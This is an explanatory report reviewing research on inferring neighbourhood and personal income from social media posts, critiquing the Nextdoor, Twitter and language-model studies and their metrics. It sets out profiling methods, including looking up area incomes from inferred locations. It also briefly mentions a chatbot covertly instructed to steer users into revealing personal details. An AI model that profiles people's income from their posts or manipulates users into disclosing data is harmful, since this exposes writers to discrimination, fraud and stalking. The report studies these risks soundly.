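# Inferring a writer's neighbourhood income from ordinary posts, and what this means for privacy safeguards on language models

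## What it means to infer income from text

Inferring income from text means using a writer's posts about other subjects to estimate how much the writer, or people in the writer's neighbourhood, earn. Researchers have built statistical models for this since the 2010s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now attempt it without being trained specifically for it, so anyone with access to a chatbot can try it by pasting in a few posts.

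Take an invented post, on a forum where nobody uses a real name:

> The 6:40 was two coaches short again, so I stood all the way to London Bridge and still missed handover. And the rent goes up in April, so that's the bike fund gone.

A careful reader can infer a fair amount from this. The writer lives on a railway line into London Bridge, and a timetable would narrow the possible stations to those with a train at 6:40. Shift workers use the word "handover", which is common on hospital wards, and Guy's Hospital is next to London Bridge station. The writer rents, and one rent rise uses up the savings for a bicycle. These details suggest a hospital worker on a modest wage, living in south-east London or beyond it. Any of these inferences could be wrong, because hotels and security firms have handovers too, and people on good salaries also complain about rent.

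Attribute inference means working out a fact about a writer, such as age or income, that the text does not state. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

If the commuter had written "I earn £26,000", that would be self-disclosure, and a reader would only have to copy the figure. In practice, self-disclosure is hard to separate from inference, because people partly state their income, as in "on a nurse's wage".

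A language model can also leak personal facts by repeating passages it memorised from its training data, and privacy research on these models long focused on that risk. Inference is a wider risk because it works on any text given to the model, as Staab and colleagues point out, including a post from this morning that was never in the training data. Keeping the commuter's posts out of every training set would therefore not prevent a model from inferring income from them.

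Re-identification means linking a pseudonymous account or text to a named person. Inference can help with this, since a few inferred attributes may be enough to single somebody out, but either can happen without the other. For example, an advertiser may only want to know that an account belongs to a low earner and never learn the person's name.

### Whose income

Personal income is what one person earns in a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Median Household Income* defines household income as the combined income of all household members aged 15 and over, whether or not they are related. In this report, neighbourhood income means the median household income of the small census area where a person lives. Half the households in the area have incomes below the median and half above, and the median is not the income of any particular resident.

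The gap between a person's income and their area's average can be large. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes average incomes for local areas of 5,000 to 15,000 people. According to ONS's *Income estimates for small areas, England and Wales* (2025), fewer than 1% of those areas had a mean disposable household income above £64,200 in the year to March 2023, after an adjustment for household size. Suppose the commuter is a healthcare assistant who takes home £22,000 and rents a spare room in one of these high-income areas. A program that predicted the area's income perfectly would give a figure at least 2.9 times her take-home pay.

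She would not be a freak case. La Jeunesse and Wheeler (2007), in *Neighborhood Income Inequality*, split the variation in household income in 359 US metropolitan areas into two parts:

total variance = variance within neighbourhoods + variance between neighbourhoods

They had no data on individual households, so they estimated total income variation from the number of households in each income bracket, calculated the variation between neighbourhoods from neighbourhood averages, and treated the remainder as variation within neighbourhoods. In each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, more than three quarters of the variation in a typical area was within neighbourhoods of about 500 households. Knowing the exact average income of every such neighbourhood would therefore have accounted for less than a quarter of the income differences between households in the same city.

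Those figures are old, and Americans have sorted themselves by income somewhat more since 1980. Even so, the Pew Research Center's *The Rise of Residential Segregation by Income* found that in 2010 only 18% of upper-income households lived in a census tract (a somewhat larger unit) where most households were upper-income. 28% of lower-income households lived in a tract where most households were lower-income.

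### The areas that stand in for neighbourhoods

There is no official map of neighbourhoods in the everyday sense, so researchers use statistics agencies' units. The sizes below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Block Groups for the 2020 Census* (2018), the ONS, and the definition of *IRIS* published by INSEE, the French statistics agency.

| Unit | Country | Usual population |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code area | United States | No set size |
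| Block group | United States | 600 to 3,000 |
| Lower layer Super Output Area (LSOA) | England and Wales | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Middle layer Super Output Area (MSOA) | England and Wales | 5,000 to 15,000 |
| IRIS, residential type | France | 1,800 to 5,000, with a design target of 2,000 |

ZIP codes describe mail delivery routes and have no boundaries of their own. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)*, the bureau approximates them by giving each inhabited census block the ZIP code that most of its addresses use, then joining the blocks that share a code. The resulting area can be in several separate pieces. ZIP codes are also coarse for measuring neighbourhood income. In *Lady and the Tramp Nextdoor*, Iqbal, Ghafouri and colleagues (2023) studied a social network whose members can talk only to verified neighbours. The 64,283 American neighbourhoods in their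 data fell into 30,872 ZIP codes, so on average about two neighbourhoods shared one income figure.

Block groups are the smallest areas for which the U.S. Census Bureau publishes survey results. The Bureau says that block groups in its main household survey are meant to be combined into larger areas rather than used individually. The survey covers only a sample of addresses, so every figure has a margin of error. Researchers usually treat the census figure as the ground truth when they score a guess, so they can mark a prediction as wrong even when it is closer than the published figure to the area's real income.

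The British figures measure income less directly. The UK census has never asked about income, as the ONS explains in its technical guide. The agency instead uses a survey of about 21,000 households in England and Wales to estimate how income relates to things it knows about every area, such as benefit claims, payroll tax records and the share of residents in managerial jobs. It then applies this relationship to all 7,264 MSOAs, including about 2,900 where it surveyed nobody. The results are means, not medians, and the method pulls the estimates for very rich and very poor areas towards the average.

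Iqbal and colleagues say their British ground truth is median incomes for LSOAs, taken from the ONS and its 2021 census update. People cannot have reported these incomes to the census. If the figures came from modelling like that just described, the study's British score partly measures how well incomes inferred from posts match another statistical model's estimates.

### Two routes to a neighbourhood's income

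To infer income directly from language, a researcher collects posts from many areas whose incomes are public and trains a statistical model to find which features of the writing go with which income. The model can then estimate a new area's income from its posts alone, without being given the area's location. Iqbal and colleagues did this by turning each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaging those numbers over each neighbourhood and fitting a regression to the averages.

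In the look-up route, somebody infers a place from clues in the text, such as a station, a local event or a regional word, and then finds the published income figure for that place. The second step is quick. The ONS bulletin on small-area incomes has a box where any visitor can type a postcode and see the local average. For American addresses, the U.S. Census Bureau's *How can I find data for ZIP Codes on data.census.gov?* explains which filter to click.

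The look-up route gives the official income figure if it identifies the right location precisely enough. If it can only narrow the location to Melbourne, which has rich and poor districts, it gives very little information about income. The direct route can roughly estimate an area's income without identifying the area, but it needs a lot of text. Iqbal and colleagues dropped every neighbourhood with fewer than ten posts, whereas a single comment can be enough to reveal a location.

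A language model simply asked for a writer's income may mix the two, and may also reason from the writer's apparent job to a typical salary. That last step estimates personal income, but people in the same job earn different amounts.

### How researchers score the guesses

Published results use several measures, and a number that looks good on one can be mediocre on another.

R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Suppose three neighbourhoods have incomes of 40, 60 and 80 thousand, and a model predicts 50, 60 and 70. The squared errors add up to 200, and the squared distances of the actual incomes from their average add up to 800, so R² is 1 − 200/800 = 0.75.

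Correlation, written r, measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line when plotted against each other, from −1 to 1. In the same example, r is 1 because the predictions rise in a straight line with the true values, even though two of the three are wrong by ten thousand. For a simple straight-line fit, R² is r squared, so a correlation looks larger than the R² for the same fit. A correlation of 0.6, for example, corresponds to an R² of 0.36. Iqbal and colleagues report an R² of 0.841 for neighbourhoods, using posts together with other data, and cite earlier work on individual Twitter users that found a correlation of 0.633, which is about 0.40 when squared.

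Even on the same scale, those two numbers measure different things, since one concerns areas and the other people. An R² of 0.8 for neighbourhoods does not imply an R² of 0.8 for the households in them. If about a fifth of the variation in income among a city's households lies between neighbourhoods, roughly what La Jeunesse and Wheeler found for 1990 and 2000, that model would explain about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of the variation among households.

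Other studies sort writers into groups, such as richer and poorer, and need different measures. One is AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.75 means that the classifier scores a random richer writer above a random poorer one 75% of the time, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's first guess is correct, so 60 right out of 100 writers is 60%. Some papers also report top-2 or top-3 accuracy, which counts a case as correct if the answer is among the first two or three guesses. A second guess helps a lot when there are only a handful of income brackets to choose from. In the Reddit study by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 62.5% on income with one guess and 87% with two.

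An accuracy figure means little without the majority baseline, the score a program would get by always giving the most common answer. If 70 writers in 100 belong to the middle bracket, answering "middle" every time scores 70%, and a model that scores 72% has learned almost nothing. Real data can be just as uneven. When Iqbal and colleagues divided American neighbourhoods into a richer and a poorer group, 70% fell into the poorer one.

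### Who wants the guess

Much of the demand for income figures for small areas is legitimate. The ONS lists government departments, local authorities, academics and commercial organisations among those who want them, and the uses include finding deprived communities. Surveys are slow and expensive, so estimating income from text that people have already published appeals to researchers.

The same estimate has commercial value. An advertiser could use it to choose who sees an offer, and a seller could use it to decide how high a price to try. A fraudster could use it to pick out victims worth targeting. Neighbourhood income may be accurate enough for fraud, since someone sending ten thousand messages can tolerate being wrong about most of the recipients. Iqbal and colleagues worried about income-based discrimination and surveillance, and Staab and colleagues list political targeting and stalking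 among the possible misuses of inferred attributes in general.

Guessing a writer's neighbourhood income from text used to require a labelled dataset and some skill in statistics, but anyone with a ready-made language model can now do it with just the text and a prompt. The text might come from a scraped public forum, a leaked archive of private messages, or a chatbot whose operator has secretly instructed it to steer the conversation towards revealing topics. Staab and colleagues tested such a chatbot on simulated users. Providers, the companies that train language models or offer them to the public, don't need any of these methods because their users send them text directly.

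## Predicting a neighbourhood's income from everything its residents post

Iqbal and colleagues studied Nextdoor, a social network only for neighbours. It suits this kind of prediction better than most social networks because new members have to confirm their home address by mail. Researchers who use Twitter usually have to rely on the place a user typed into a profile, or on location tags, which record where the user was when posting.

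Between November 2020 and September 2021, Iqbal and colleagues collected 2,201,051 posts from 64,283 neighbourhoods in the United States and 351,894 posts from 3,325 neighbourhoods in the ten most populous British cities, an average of about 34 posts per American neighbourhood and 106 per British one. They matched each American neighbourhood to a ZIP code and each British one to an LSOA, then assigned it that area's official median income, population and crime rate. Scotland has no LSOAs, and Iqbal and colleagues do not explain how they handled Glasgow and Edinburgh, two of the ten British cities.

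They put their American coverage at 76.2% of all neighbourhoods, which may be too high. The University of Michigan's *Where do Nextdoor communities exist—and what do they talk about?* (2024) gives a total of about 220,000 Nextdoor neighbourhoods, and their 64,283 would be 29% of that. The network may have grown or redrawn its boundaries between the two studies.

### From posts to a predicted income

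Iqbal and colleagues first removed web addresses, mentions of other users and similar clutter from the posts. After they dropped the neighbourhoods with very few posts, 63,587 American and 3,282 British ones remained. They turned each post into a list of 768 numbers using a sentence-embedding model, a neural network that gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings.

Next they averaged the lists position by position. If each list had only two numbers, a neighbourhood whose three posts had the lists (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) would have an average of (0.6, 0.4). Averaging smooths out the oddities of single posts.

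A linear regression turns those averages into an income:

predicted income = a + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + …

Here m₁ and m₂ are the neighbourhood's averages, and the constant a and the weights b₁ and b₂ are the same for every neighbourhood. With a = 20, b₁ = 50 and b₂ = 10, the predicted income in the example is 20 + 30 + 4 = 54 thousand. The program chooses the weights that best fit neighbourhoods whose incomes it has been given. Iqbal and colleagues trained on 70% of their neighbourhoods and tested on the other 30%. Their method, Lasso regression, penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, which makes the formula less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

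### Crime talk and sentiment

The 768 numbers have no readable meaning, so a successful prediction does not show how posts from rich and poor neighbourhoods differ. Iqbal and colleagues looked at two things people can interpret: how much residents discussed crime and how positive their posts were.

To find posts about crime, the researchers compared each post's embedding with official descriptions of crimes and counted the post if the two were similar enough. They chose the cut-off by comparing the results with a human reader's labels for 2,000 posts, and at that cut-off the method agreed almost perfectly with the reader. It classed a quarter of American posts and 35% of British posts as being about crime.

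In the United States, residents of the richest fifth of areas discussed crime 1.6 times as much as everybody else, and in Britain they discussed it 1.47 times as much. Yet recorded crime was 1.24 times as high in the poorer American areas and 1.36 times as high in the poorer British ones. Relative to recorded crime, people in richer areas talked about crime roughly twice as much in both countries. Theft, drugs and disorder came up more often than violence. The amount of crime talk rose and fell with recorded crime in richer areas but not in the poorest ones.

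The researchers measured sentiment with a program that scores text from negative to positive using a dictionary and a set of rules. Posts from the richest fifth scored 1.37 times higher in the United States and 1.42 times higher in Britain. The scale has no natural unit, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

Some of these differences may come from who joins. The richest American areas had fewer than 8 residents for every registered member, compared with as many as 18 in poorer areas. Iqbal and colleagues warn that members may be the richest people in their neighbourhoods. They also found that the numbers of posts and members correlated with population at 0.83 or above, and concluded that their data were representative. But areas with more residents tend to have more members and posts anyway, so those correlations cannot show that the people who post resemble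 their neighbours.

### How much comes from the words

In their abstract, Iqbal and colleagues report an R² of 0.841 for income and 0.77 for inequality, though neither result comes from text alone.

| What the model received | What it predicted | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Post embeddings only, United States | Income | 0.35 |
| Post embeddings only, Britain | Income | 0.59 |
| Nextdoor features, without embeddings or the inequality index | Income | 0.686 |
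| All features, including the inequality index | Income | 0.841 |
| Nextdoor features, without embeddings or income | Inequality | 0.59 |
| All features, including income | Inequality | 0.77 |

In their introduction, Iqbal and colleagues give the text-only result as "up to 0.69". That is the British score on the data used to fit the formula. The score on British neighbourhoods held back for testing was 0.59.

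The American R² of 0.35 shows that posts help predict a neighbourhood's income, but not very precisely. The typical error is only about 19% smaller than if the model had guessed the average income for every neighbourhood. It is 36% smaller at an R² of 0.59 and 60% smaller at 0.841.

To get from the text-only scores to 0.841, Iqbal and colleagues added other inputs and reduced the 768 embedding averages to five numbers. Three of the added inputs were ratios of crime discussed on Nextdoor to crime officially recorded, one for each broad type of crime. The others were an index of income inequality in the surrounding area, the number of registered members, and the length and readability of posts. When the researchers ranked the inputs by how much one of their models relied on them, the three crime ratios together scored 0.369, the inequality index 0.124 and the embeddings 0.119.

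Two of these inputs make it hard to tell how much the posts themselves reveal. The inequality index is calculated from local incomes, including the one the model is supposed to predict. The crime ratios require the area's official crime rate, and anyone who can supply that knows where the area is and could look up its income. A statistics office might reasonably use crime records to fill a gap in its income map, but for someone who has only anonymous posts, the text-only scores are the relevant ones.

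The model without embeddings, which apparently still had the crime ratios, scored 0.686, higher than text alone did in either country. The comparison is rough because Iqbal and colleagues do not say which country the 0.686 is for and tried several kinds of model, not just Lasso. Still, it suggests the embeddings contributed less to the headline result than the paper's title and abstract imply.

The team's earlier work was more cautious. In *Exploring Online Manifestations of Real-World Inequalities*, Iqbal, Tyson and colleagues (2022) used official crime rates, population, median age and household counts alongside Nextdoor activity. They left for future work whether online activity alone could predict income. A year later, in the conference slides *Exploring online manifestations of real-world inequalities on the Nextdoor Social Network*, Iqbal (2023) asked whether one can tell rich from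 poor "just from the text", and listed the discussed-to-official crime ratio among the inputs on the same slide.

The institutions' publicity then presented a result about neighbourhoods as one about individuals, although the data contained no individual's income. Queen Mary University of London titled its press release *Social media posts can be used to track individuals' income* (2023), and IMDEA Networks (2023), the Spanish institute where two of the researchers worked, announced a finding about how "you behave on the Internet according to your income level". The paper's own wording makes this confusion easy, since one of its research questions is about predicting the income "of a user".

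### Neighbourhoods that share an answer

Some of the incomes used to test the model may also have appeared in its training data, which would make the test unfair. American neighbourhoods in the same ZIP code shared an income figure, and there were about two neighbourhoods per ZIP code on average. Iqbal and colleagues give the same counts in the conference version of the paper. They describe the 70/30 split but don't mention keeping neighbourhoods from the same ZIP code together. If the split was random and every ZIP code held exactly two neighbourhoods, 70% of the test neighbourhoods would have shared a ZIP code, and therefore an income figure, with a neighbourhood in the training data. For a test neighbourhood in a ZIP code with three neighbourhoods, the chance of this is 91%.

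This inflates the score if the model can recognise the twin. Twins shared an official crime rate as well as an income, and their inequality indices would have been nearly identical, so the fuller models had ample information for recognising them. Text gives weaker clues, though people in adjoining neighbourhoods mention the same schools and shops, and Iqbal and colleagues do not report removing place names. But a single set of weights has little capacity to memorise 30,000 ZIP codes, so the American text-only score is probably less inflated than the 0.841.

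They cite a low error on the test data, 0.159 for income, as evidence against overfitting. They call this a root mean square error, but it is also exactly 1 − 0.841, which would be the mean squared error if they had rescaled incomes to have a variance of 1. It may therefore be the 0.841 result written another way. In any case, a low test error is not evidence against overfitting when the test answers also appear in the training data.

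Shared answers do not explain the higher British score, because the British data averaged only 1.3 neighbourhoods per LSOA. The British data also had three times as many posts per neighbourhood, which probably helped. Geography may have helped too, since 61% of the British neighbourhoods were in London, and a model that only learned to tell London posts from Bradford posts would account for some of the variation in income. The British incomes were also probably estimates from a statistical model (see the previous section).

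A stricter test would hold back whole cities or regions. Giorgi, Guntuku and colleagues (2021) did something similar in *Well-Being Depends on Social Comparison*, with 5.9 million Twitter users in 1,784 American counties. They split the users into ten groups for testing and kept everybody from a county in the same group, so the model was never tested on residents of a county it had trained on. They were predicting happiness, so their scores cannot be compared directly with the Nextdoor results, but the same procedure would work for income.

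### What "inequality" means in the Nextdoor study

Iqbal and colleagues had no official statistics on income inequality within neighbourhoods, so they measured differences between the median incomes of nearby neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood where surgeons live next door to cleaners therefore counts as equal if the areas around it have the same median. This measure misses most income differences, because household incomes vary more within neighbourhoods than between them.

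"Nearby" meant within 25 miles in the United States and within 3 miles in Britain. The American circle covers about 70 times the area and can include a whole city and its suburbs, so the two countries' figures describe different things.

For the calculation they cite the Atkinson index, which runs from 0, when all incomes are equal, towards 1:

A = 1 − (1/μ) × [(1/N) Σ yᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

In this formula, yᵢ is the income of each of the N neighbourhoods, μ is their mean, and ε, the inequality aversion, sets how heavily the index weighs low incomes. If two neighbourhoods have incomes of 16 and 64 thousand and ε is 0.5, the square roots of the incomes are 4 and 8, their average is 6, and 6 squared is 36. The mean income is 40, so A = 1 − 36/40 = 0.1.

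Iqbal and colleagues write that they set ε to zero to avoid assumptions about the impact of inequality. The expression in square brackets then equals the mean income, so A = 1 − μ/μ = 0 whatever the incomes are. For both neighbourhoods above, A = 1 − 40/40 = 0. The printed formula is the same in the preprint and the conference version.

They cannot have used that formula, because an index that is always zero could not distinguish one neighbourhood from another. Presumably they used a different value of ε or a different formula and misreported it. Until they correct the error, nobody can reproduce the 0.77 or say exactly what it measures.

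The design also made inequality easy to predict for reasons unrelated to language. Each neighbourhood's inequality index was calculated from a circle around it, so two neighbourhoods a mile apart have almost the same index, and a random split would often put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

A neighbourhood's surroundings seemed to matter, if the index at least ranked areas in a sensible order. Rich neighbourhoods surrounded by equally rich ones discussed crime the most and wrote the most positive posts, while poor neighbourhoods surrounded by equally poor ones discussed crime the least and wrote the most negative posts.

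### Tweets and deprivation in London

*Tracking “Gross Community Happiness” from Tweets* (Quercia, Ellis and colleagues, 2012) had already linked cheerful posts to better-off areas. The study began with about 250,000 Twitter followers of three British newspapers. Only 1,323 gave a London neighbourhood as their location, and removing likely spam accounts left 573. They lived in 51 census areas, about 11 people to an area.

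The researchers scored the tweets for positive and negative words, averaged the scores by area and compared them with the Index of Multiple Deprivation, an official ranking of English neighbourhoods. Tweets from less deprived areas were more positive, with a correlation of 0.350. A second method, which learned from tweets containing smiling and frowning faces, gave a correlation of 0.365, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in deprivation. *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* (2015) describes the same pattern in a study of every American state and nearly 400 urban areas, where happier tweets went with higher household incomes.

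Income makes up 22.5% of the deprivation index, which also covers areas such as health, education and crime (*Data-Driven Socio-Economic Deprivation Prediction via Dimensionality Reduction*, 2023). A model could therefore predict deprivation fairly well but predict income poorly.

In *Talk of the City*, Quercia, Ò Séaghdha and Crowcroft (2012) studied what the same 573 people tweeted about. A program sorted the words of their tweets into 100 topics based on which words tended to occur together. People in better-off areas wrote more about holidays, green energy and sport, while people in deprived areas wrote more about celebrities and more often in Spanish or Portuguese. No single topic correlated with deprivation at more than about 0.13, but a regression on all 100 gave an R² of 0.32.

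They describe no test on tweets that weren't used to fit the regression, which matters a great deal with 100 topics and only 573 people. If the topic scores had been random numbers, the regression would still have produced an R² of about 0.17. The usual correction for the number of inputs lowers the R² from 0.32 to about 0.18.

Adding tweets tagged with a London location, which could come from visitors as well as residents, raised R² to 0.49. Some of the new topics reflected particular places. The one most strongly associated with deprivation, at 0.37, had "hackney" among its top words and came from people at CityCamp, an event about innovation in local government held in that deprived borough. This topic is useful for guessing the area's deprivation because it points to Hackney, but it could badly mislead anyone guessing the income of the people who wrote the tweets.

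### Who speaks for an American county

In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019) measured how much Twitter users in a county differ from its population as a whole. They estimated the age, education and income of 6.06 million users in 2,041 counties from their tweets. In the average county, the typical user was 22, while the typical resident was 39 according to census figures. About 40% of users had a degree, compared with 22% of residents.

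Income was harder to determine because two sources disagreed on whether the people tweeting were richer or poorer than average. The estimates from language put the users' median income at $36,437, below the census figure of $48,280. Survey data from the Pew Research Center implied about $58,660 for Twitter users nationally, above the census figure.

Pollsters adjust for an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to under-represented groups. Giorgi, Lynn and their co-authors tried this when using tweets to predict counties' heart disease deaths, suicide rates, self-rated health and life satisfaction. The standard methods did not improve the predictions and often made them worse, partly because some groups had very few users in a county. Handling those small groups and the errors in estimated ages and incomes better raised R² by 17.8% on average. Nobody seems to have tried a similar correction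 on the Nextdoor posts, where the imbalance between rich and poor areas is already known.

Language associated with low income in an area may also be associated with other characteristics of its residents, such as ethnicity. A University of Basel and NTNU study of 30 million American tweets found clearer signs of depression in counties that were poorer and had larger ethnic minorities, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Social media can reveal who needs the most help*. A model trained on such tweets could learn to predict income partly from signs of ethnicity, and would then misjudge the income of a prosperous area with a large minority population.

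Cheerful posts in rich areas may reflect the writers' own money more than their surroundings. In the county study of happiness by Giorgi and colleagues, people in richer counties seemed happier. But among people with the same income, those in richer counties seemed slightly less happy. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers estimated both happiness and personal income from the same people's tweets.

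### Asking a language model about Leeds and Bradford

All of these studies trained a model, or fitted a regression, on areas whose statistics were already known. In *Beyond Gentrification*, Comber, Asher and colleagues (2026) also asked a general-purpose language model to judge small areas directly. They started with 5.1 million location-tagged tweets from Leeds and Bradford between 2014 and 2019. They used the language model Llama 3.3 to pick out posts by ordinary people, then assigned these to LSOAs, which left 1.6 million. They then gave an Anthropic model samples of tweets from each LSOA and year.

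In the prompt, Comber and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10 on five scales: economic vitality, displacement pressure (such as rent rises and evictions), social cohesion, physical environment and demographic change. They averaged the ratings for each area, giving more weight to years with more tweets, and compared the averages with official trends.

Where unemployment had risen faster, the model tended to rate the physical environment and social cohesion lower, with correlations of −0.277 and −0.266. The ratings' correlations with house prices relative to nearby areas were no larger than 0.09 in either direction, and those with the share of residents in professional jobs were no larger than 0.04.

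This is a poor test of whether a language model can infer an area's income. The researchers didn't ask the model for income, and they compared its ratings with changes over six years, but a poor area can improve quickly and still be poor. About 72% of the tweets came from 2014, and by 2019 the median LSOA with any tweets had six, so the ratings mostly describe the start of the period whose trends they were supposed to match. The location tags also show where people tweeted, which may not be where they lived.

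Comber and colleagues tried an older technique on the same tweets. They measured how close each tweet's wording was to two lists of words, one about gentrification, such as "artisan" and "upmarket", and one about decline, such as "derelict" and "poverty". The two scores correlated at 0.896, so an area that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. The difference between the scores was more useful. Areas that leaned towards the gentrification words had slower growth in professional jobs, with a correlation of −0.309, which is the opposite of what one might expect. For a group of affluent villages with this pattern, the researchers suggest that professionals had already moved in and left little room for growth. If they are right, the wording of the tweets reflected how well off those places already were, and comparing it with income levels might have produced a stronger result.

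## Predicting income from one writer's language

Averaging posts across a neighbourhood smooths out differences between residents, so a method that works for an area may do badly on one writer. Most studies of single writers used Twitter, where researchers could collect thousands of posts per person but could not see anyone's income. They usually substituted something easier to find, such as the average pay for the person's job or the median income of the area around their home. The accuracy they report depends heavily on which substitute they chose.

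### Why language varies with class

Languages often have two ways to say the same thing. An English speaker can say "playing" or "playin'", and a French speaker can say "je ne fume pas" (I don't smoke) or drop the "ne". The American linguist William Labov pioneered counting how often different social groups make each choice, most famously in New York City.

*Socioeconomic Dependencies of Linguistic Patterns in Twitter* (Levy Abitbol, Karsai and colleagues, 2018) summarises research which found that listeners associate standard forms with education and prestige, and non-standard forms with solidarity and loyalty to a local group. People may therefore keep using a non-standard form even though they know the standard one. They also use more standard forms in formal situations, so a cover letter and a message to a friend can give different impressions of the same writer's class.

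The British sociologist Basil Bernstein argued in 1960 that higher-class families encourage their children to use language for abstract thinking, while lower-class families use it more for concrete matters.

Levy Abitbol and colleagues looked for three signs of class in tweets by 110,369 people in France: how often they kept the "ne" in negations, how often they wrote plural endings correctly, and how many different words they used relative to their number of tweets. French plural endings are usually silent, so writers can't spell them by sound, and leaving them out is the most common spelling error among French adults. The researchers treated the place where each person tweeted most often as home and looked up the average income of the 200-metre square around it.

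The researchers then sorted the users into 20 to 50 income bands, averaging at least 2,200 people each, and compared each band's average language with its income. The R² was 0.19 for "ne", 0.59 for plurals and 0.70 for vocabulary. They warn that the pattern holds only across bands, because individuals' language varies too much for it to show up among single users.

Even for the bands, income may not be the cause. Use of "ne" and of plural endings followed population density more closely than income, and people in the south of France wrote more standard French than people in the north. The vocabulary measure divides the number of different words by the number of tweets. People repeat themselves more as they write more, so frequent tweeters get a low score whatever their class.

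Another possible sign is how hard a text is to read. Readability formulas combine features such as sentence length and syllables per word, and most give harder texts a higher score. Davenport and DeLine (2014), in *The Readability of Tweets and their Geographic Correlation with Education*, analysed 17.4 million tweets and found that average readability in a ZIP code was correlated with its share of college graduates. *You Write Like You Eat* (2019) studied restaurant reviews, using the restaurant's price range as a stand-in for the reviewer's income and readability to check whether that stand-in was reasonable.

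Differences in language between richer and poorer writers can be very small. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, compared 1,988 posts from Reddit communities about poverty and frugality with 1,689 from communities about pastimes such as golf and sailing. A formula that estimates the American school grade needed to understand a text gave averages of 7.18 and 7.36. The difference, less than a fifth of a school year, is statistically significant over thousands of posts but too small to place one writer. The comparison is also rough, since a rich person who posts about saving money would count as lower-status.

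In the same study, people in the lower-status communities used more verbs, pronouns and adverbs, while those in the higher-status ones used longer words. When Bassignana and colleagues prompted four language models to continue the posts and included the writer's class, all four exaggerated the difference in word length. If models use the same stereotypes to predict a writer's class, they will give too much weight to signs such as word length.

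### Predicting the pay for somebody's job

Most later work builds on a 2015 study by Preoţiuc-Pietro, Volkova and colleagues, *Studying User Income through Language, Behaviour and Affect in Social Media*. They searched Twitter for profiles that mentioned job titles from the UK's official list of occupations. Two of them read the profiles and removed about half, including company accounts and profiles such as "spare time guitarist". This left 5,191 users in 55 occupational groups.

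The researchers assigned each user the average British pay in 2013 for their occupational group, such as £10,793 for a hairdresser and £50,952 for a production manager. They also downloaded up to 3,200 tweets per user, for a total of 10.8 million and an average of about 2,080 each.

To turn the tweets into numbers, the researchers sorted about 71,000 common words into 200 clusters of words that people use in similar ways. One cluster contained "hair", "comb" and "eyebrows", and another "prosecution", "indictment" and "alleged". Each user's tweets then became a list of 200 numbers showing how often words from each cluster appeared. They trained several kinds of model on these lists and other information, and tested them on users left out of the training.

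| What the model received | Correlation with assigned income | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile statistics, such as number of followers | 0.372 | 0.14 | £11,291 |
| Traits guessed from the text, such as age and education | 0.364 | 0.13 | £10,110 |
| Emotions guessed from the text | 0.371 | 0.14 | £10,980 |
| Simple counts, such as links and retweets | 0.355 | 0.13 | £11,456 |
| Word clusters | 0.608 | 0.37 | £9,621 |
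| Everything combined | 0.633 | 0.40 | £9,535 |

The R² column gives the squared correlations. The word clusters alone predicted income nearly as well as all the features together, which reduced the average error by only £86. An average error of £9,535 is large when the average assigned income was about £32,500, although the researchers describe this accuracy as high.

Better-paid users wrote more about politics, charities and business, and worse-paid users swore more. Some of the word clusters seemed to indicate a user's job directly. Hairdressers had one of the lowest incomes in the data, and the cluster about hair was among the ten most informative. A model can learn to predict an income of £10,793 for people who often write "comb" and "trimmed" without learning anything about how poorer people write.

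The test made this kind of learning easy. There were about 94 users per occupation group, and Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues don't mention keeping any occupation out of the training data, so that data almost certainly included people with the same occupation as nearly everyone in the test. The model could get a user's income exactly right just by recognising their occupation. A test on occupations missing from the training data would show how much of the signal comes from class rather than from talk about work.

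All 5,191 people had chosen to state their job on Twitter, and people who do that may also tweet about work more than others. Many of them may not have been British. The most informative cluster was about politics, and its top words included "republican", "gop" and "congressional". The researchers did not determine where users lived, so they would have given an American lawyer the average British income for lawyers.

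The model also reproduces differences between social groups. On average, users whom a program classed as female had assigned incomes 79% as high as those it classed as male. Everyone in an occupation group was assigned the same income, so this gap must come from the different jobs the two groups had, not from unequal pay for the same job. Users classed as African American had an average assigned income of £24,944, compared with £32,621 for those classed as white. A model that relies on such differences will tend to underestimate the income of a well-paid Black woman.

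Emotional tone was a less consistent sign of income. The better-paid Twitter users wrote fewer positive and fewer negative posts, whereas Iqbal and colleagues found more positive Nextdoor posts in richer neighbourhoods. People may use Twitter for work and Nextdoor for chatting to neighbours, in which case a rule learned on one site could fail on the other.

### What the accounts you follow add

*Predicting Twitter user socioeconomic attributes with network and language information* (Aletras and Chamberlain, 2018) tested whether the accounts people follow reveal as much as their words do. It covered the 4,625 people from the earlier study whose accounts were still public, and the 53,199 accounts that at least ten of those people followed.

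Their program started at one account and took 80 random steps, each to a connected account. After many of these walks, it gave similar lists of numbers to accounts that had often appeared near each other. Two people who follow the same trade magazines and colleagues would get similar lists, even if they never wrote to each other.

These lists predicted occupation-based income with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.60 for the word clusters on the same people. Using both gave 0.64, a small gain that suggests the two kinds of information mostly overlap, although Aletras and Chamberlain call them complementary. In practice, the lists have the advantage of working even for people who write nothing. Earlier research cited by Aletras and Chamberlain found that about a third of Twitter users had posted no more than once.

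### People who reported their own income

An occupation's average pay doesn't show how incomes differ within it. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) point out in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* that an accountant at a big consultancy probably earns more than one who advises small firms from home. They therefore asked people directly about their incomes.

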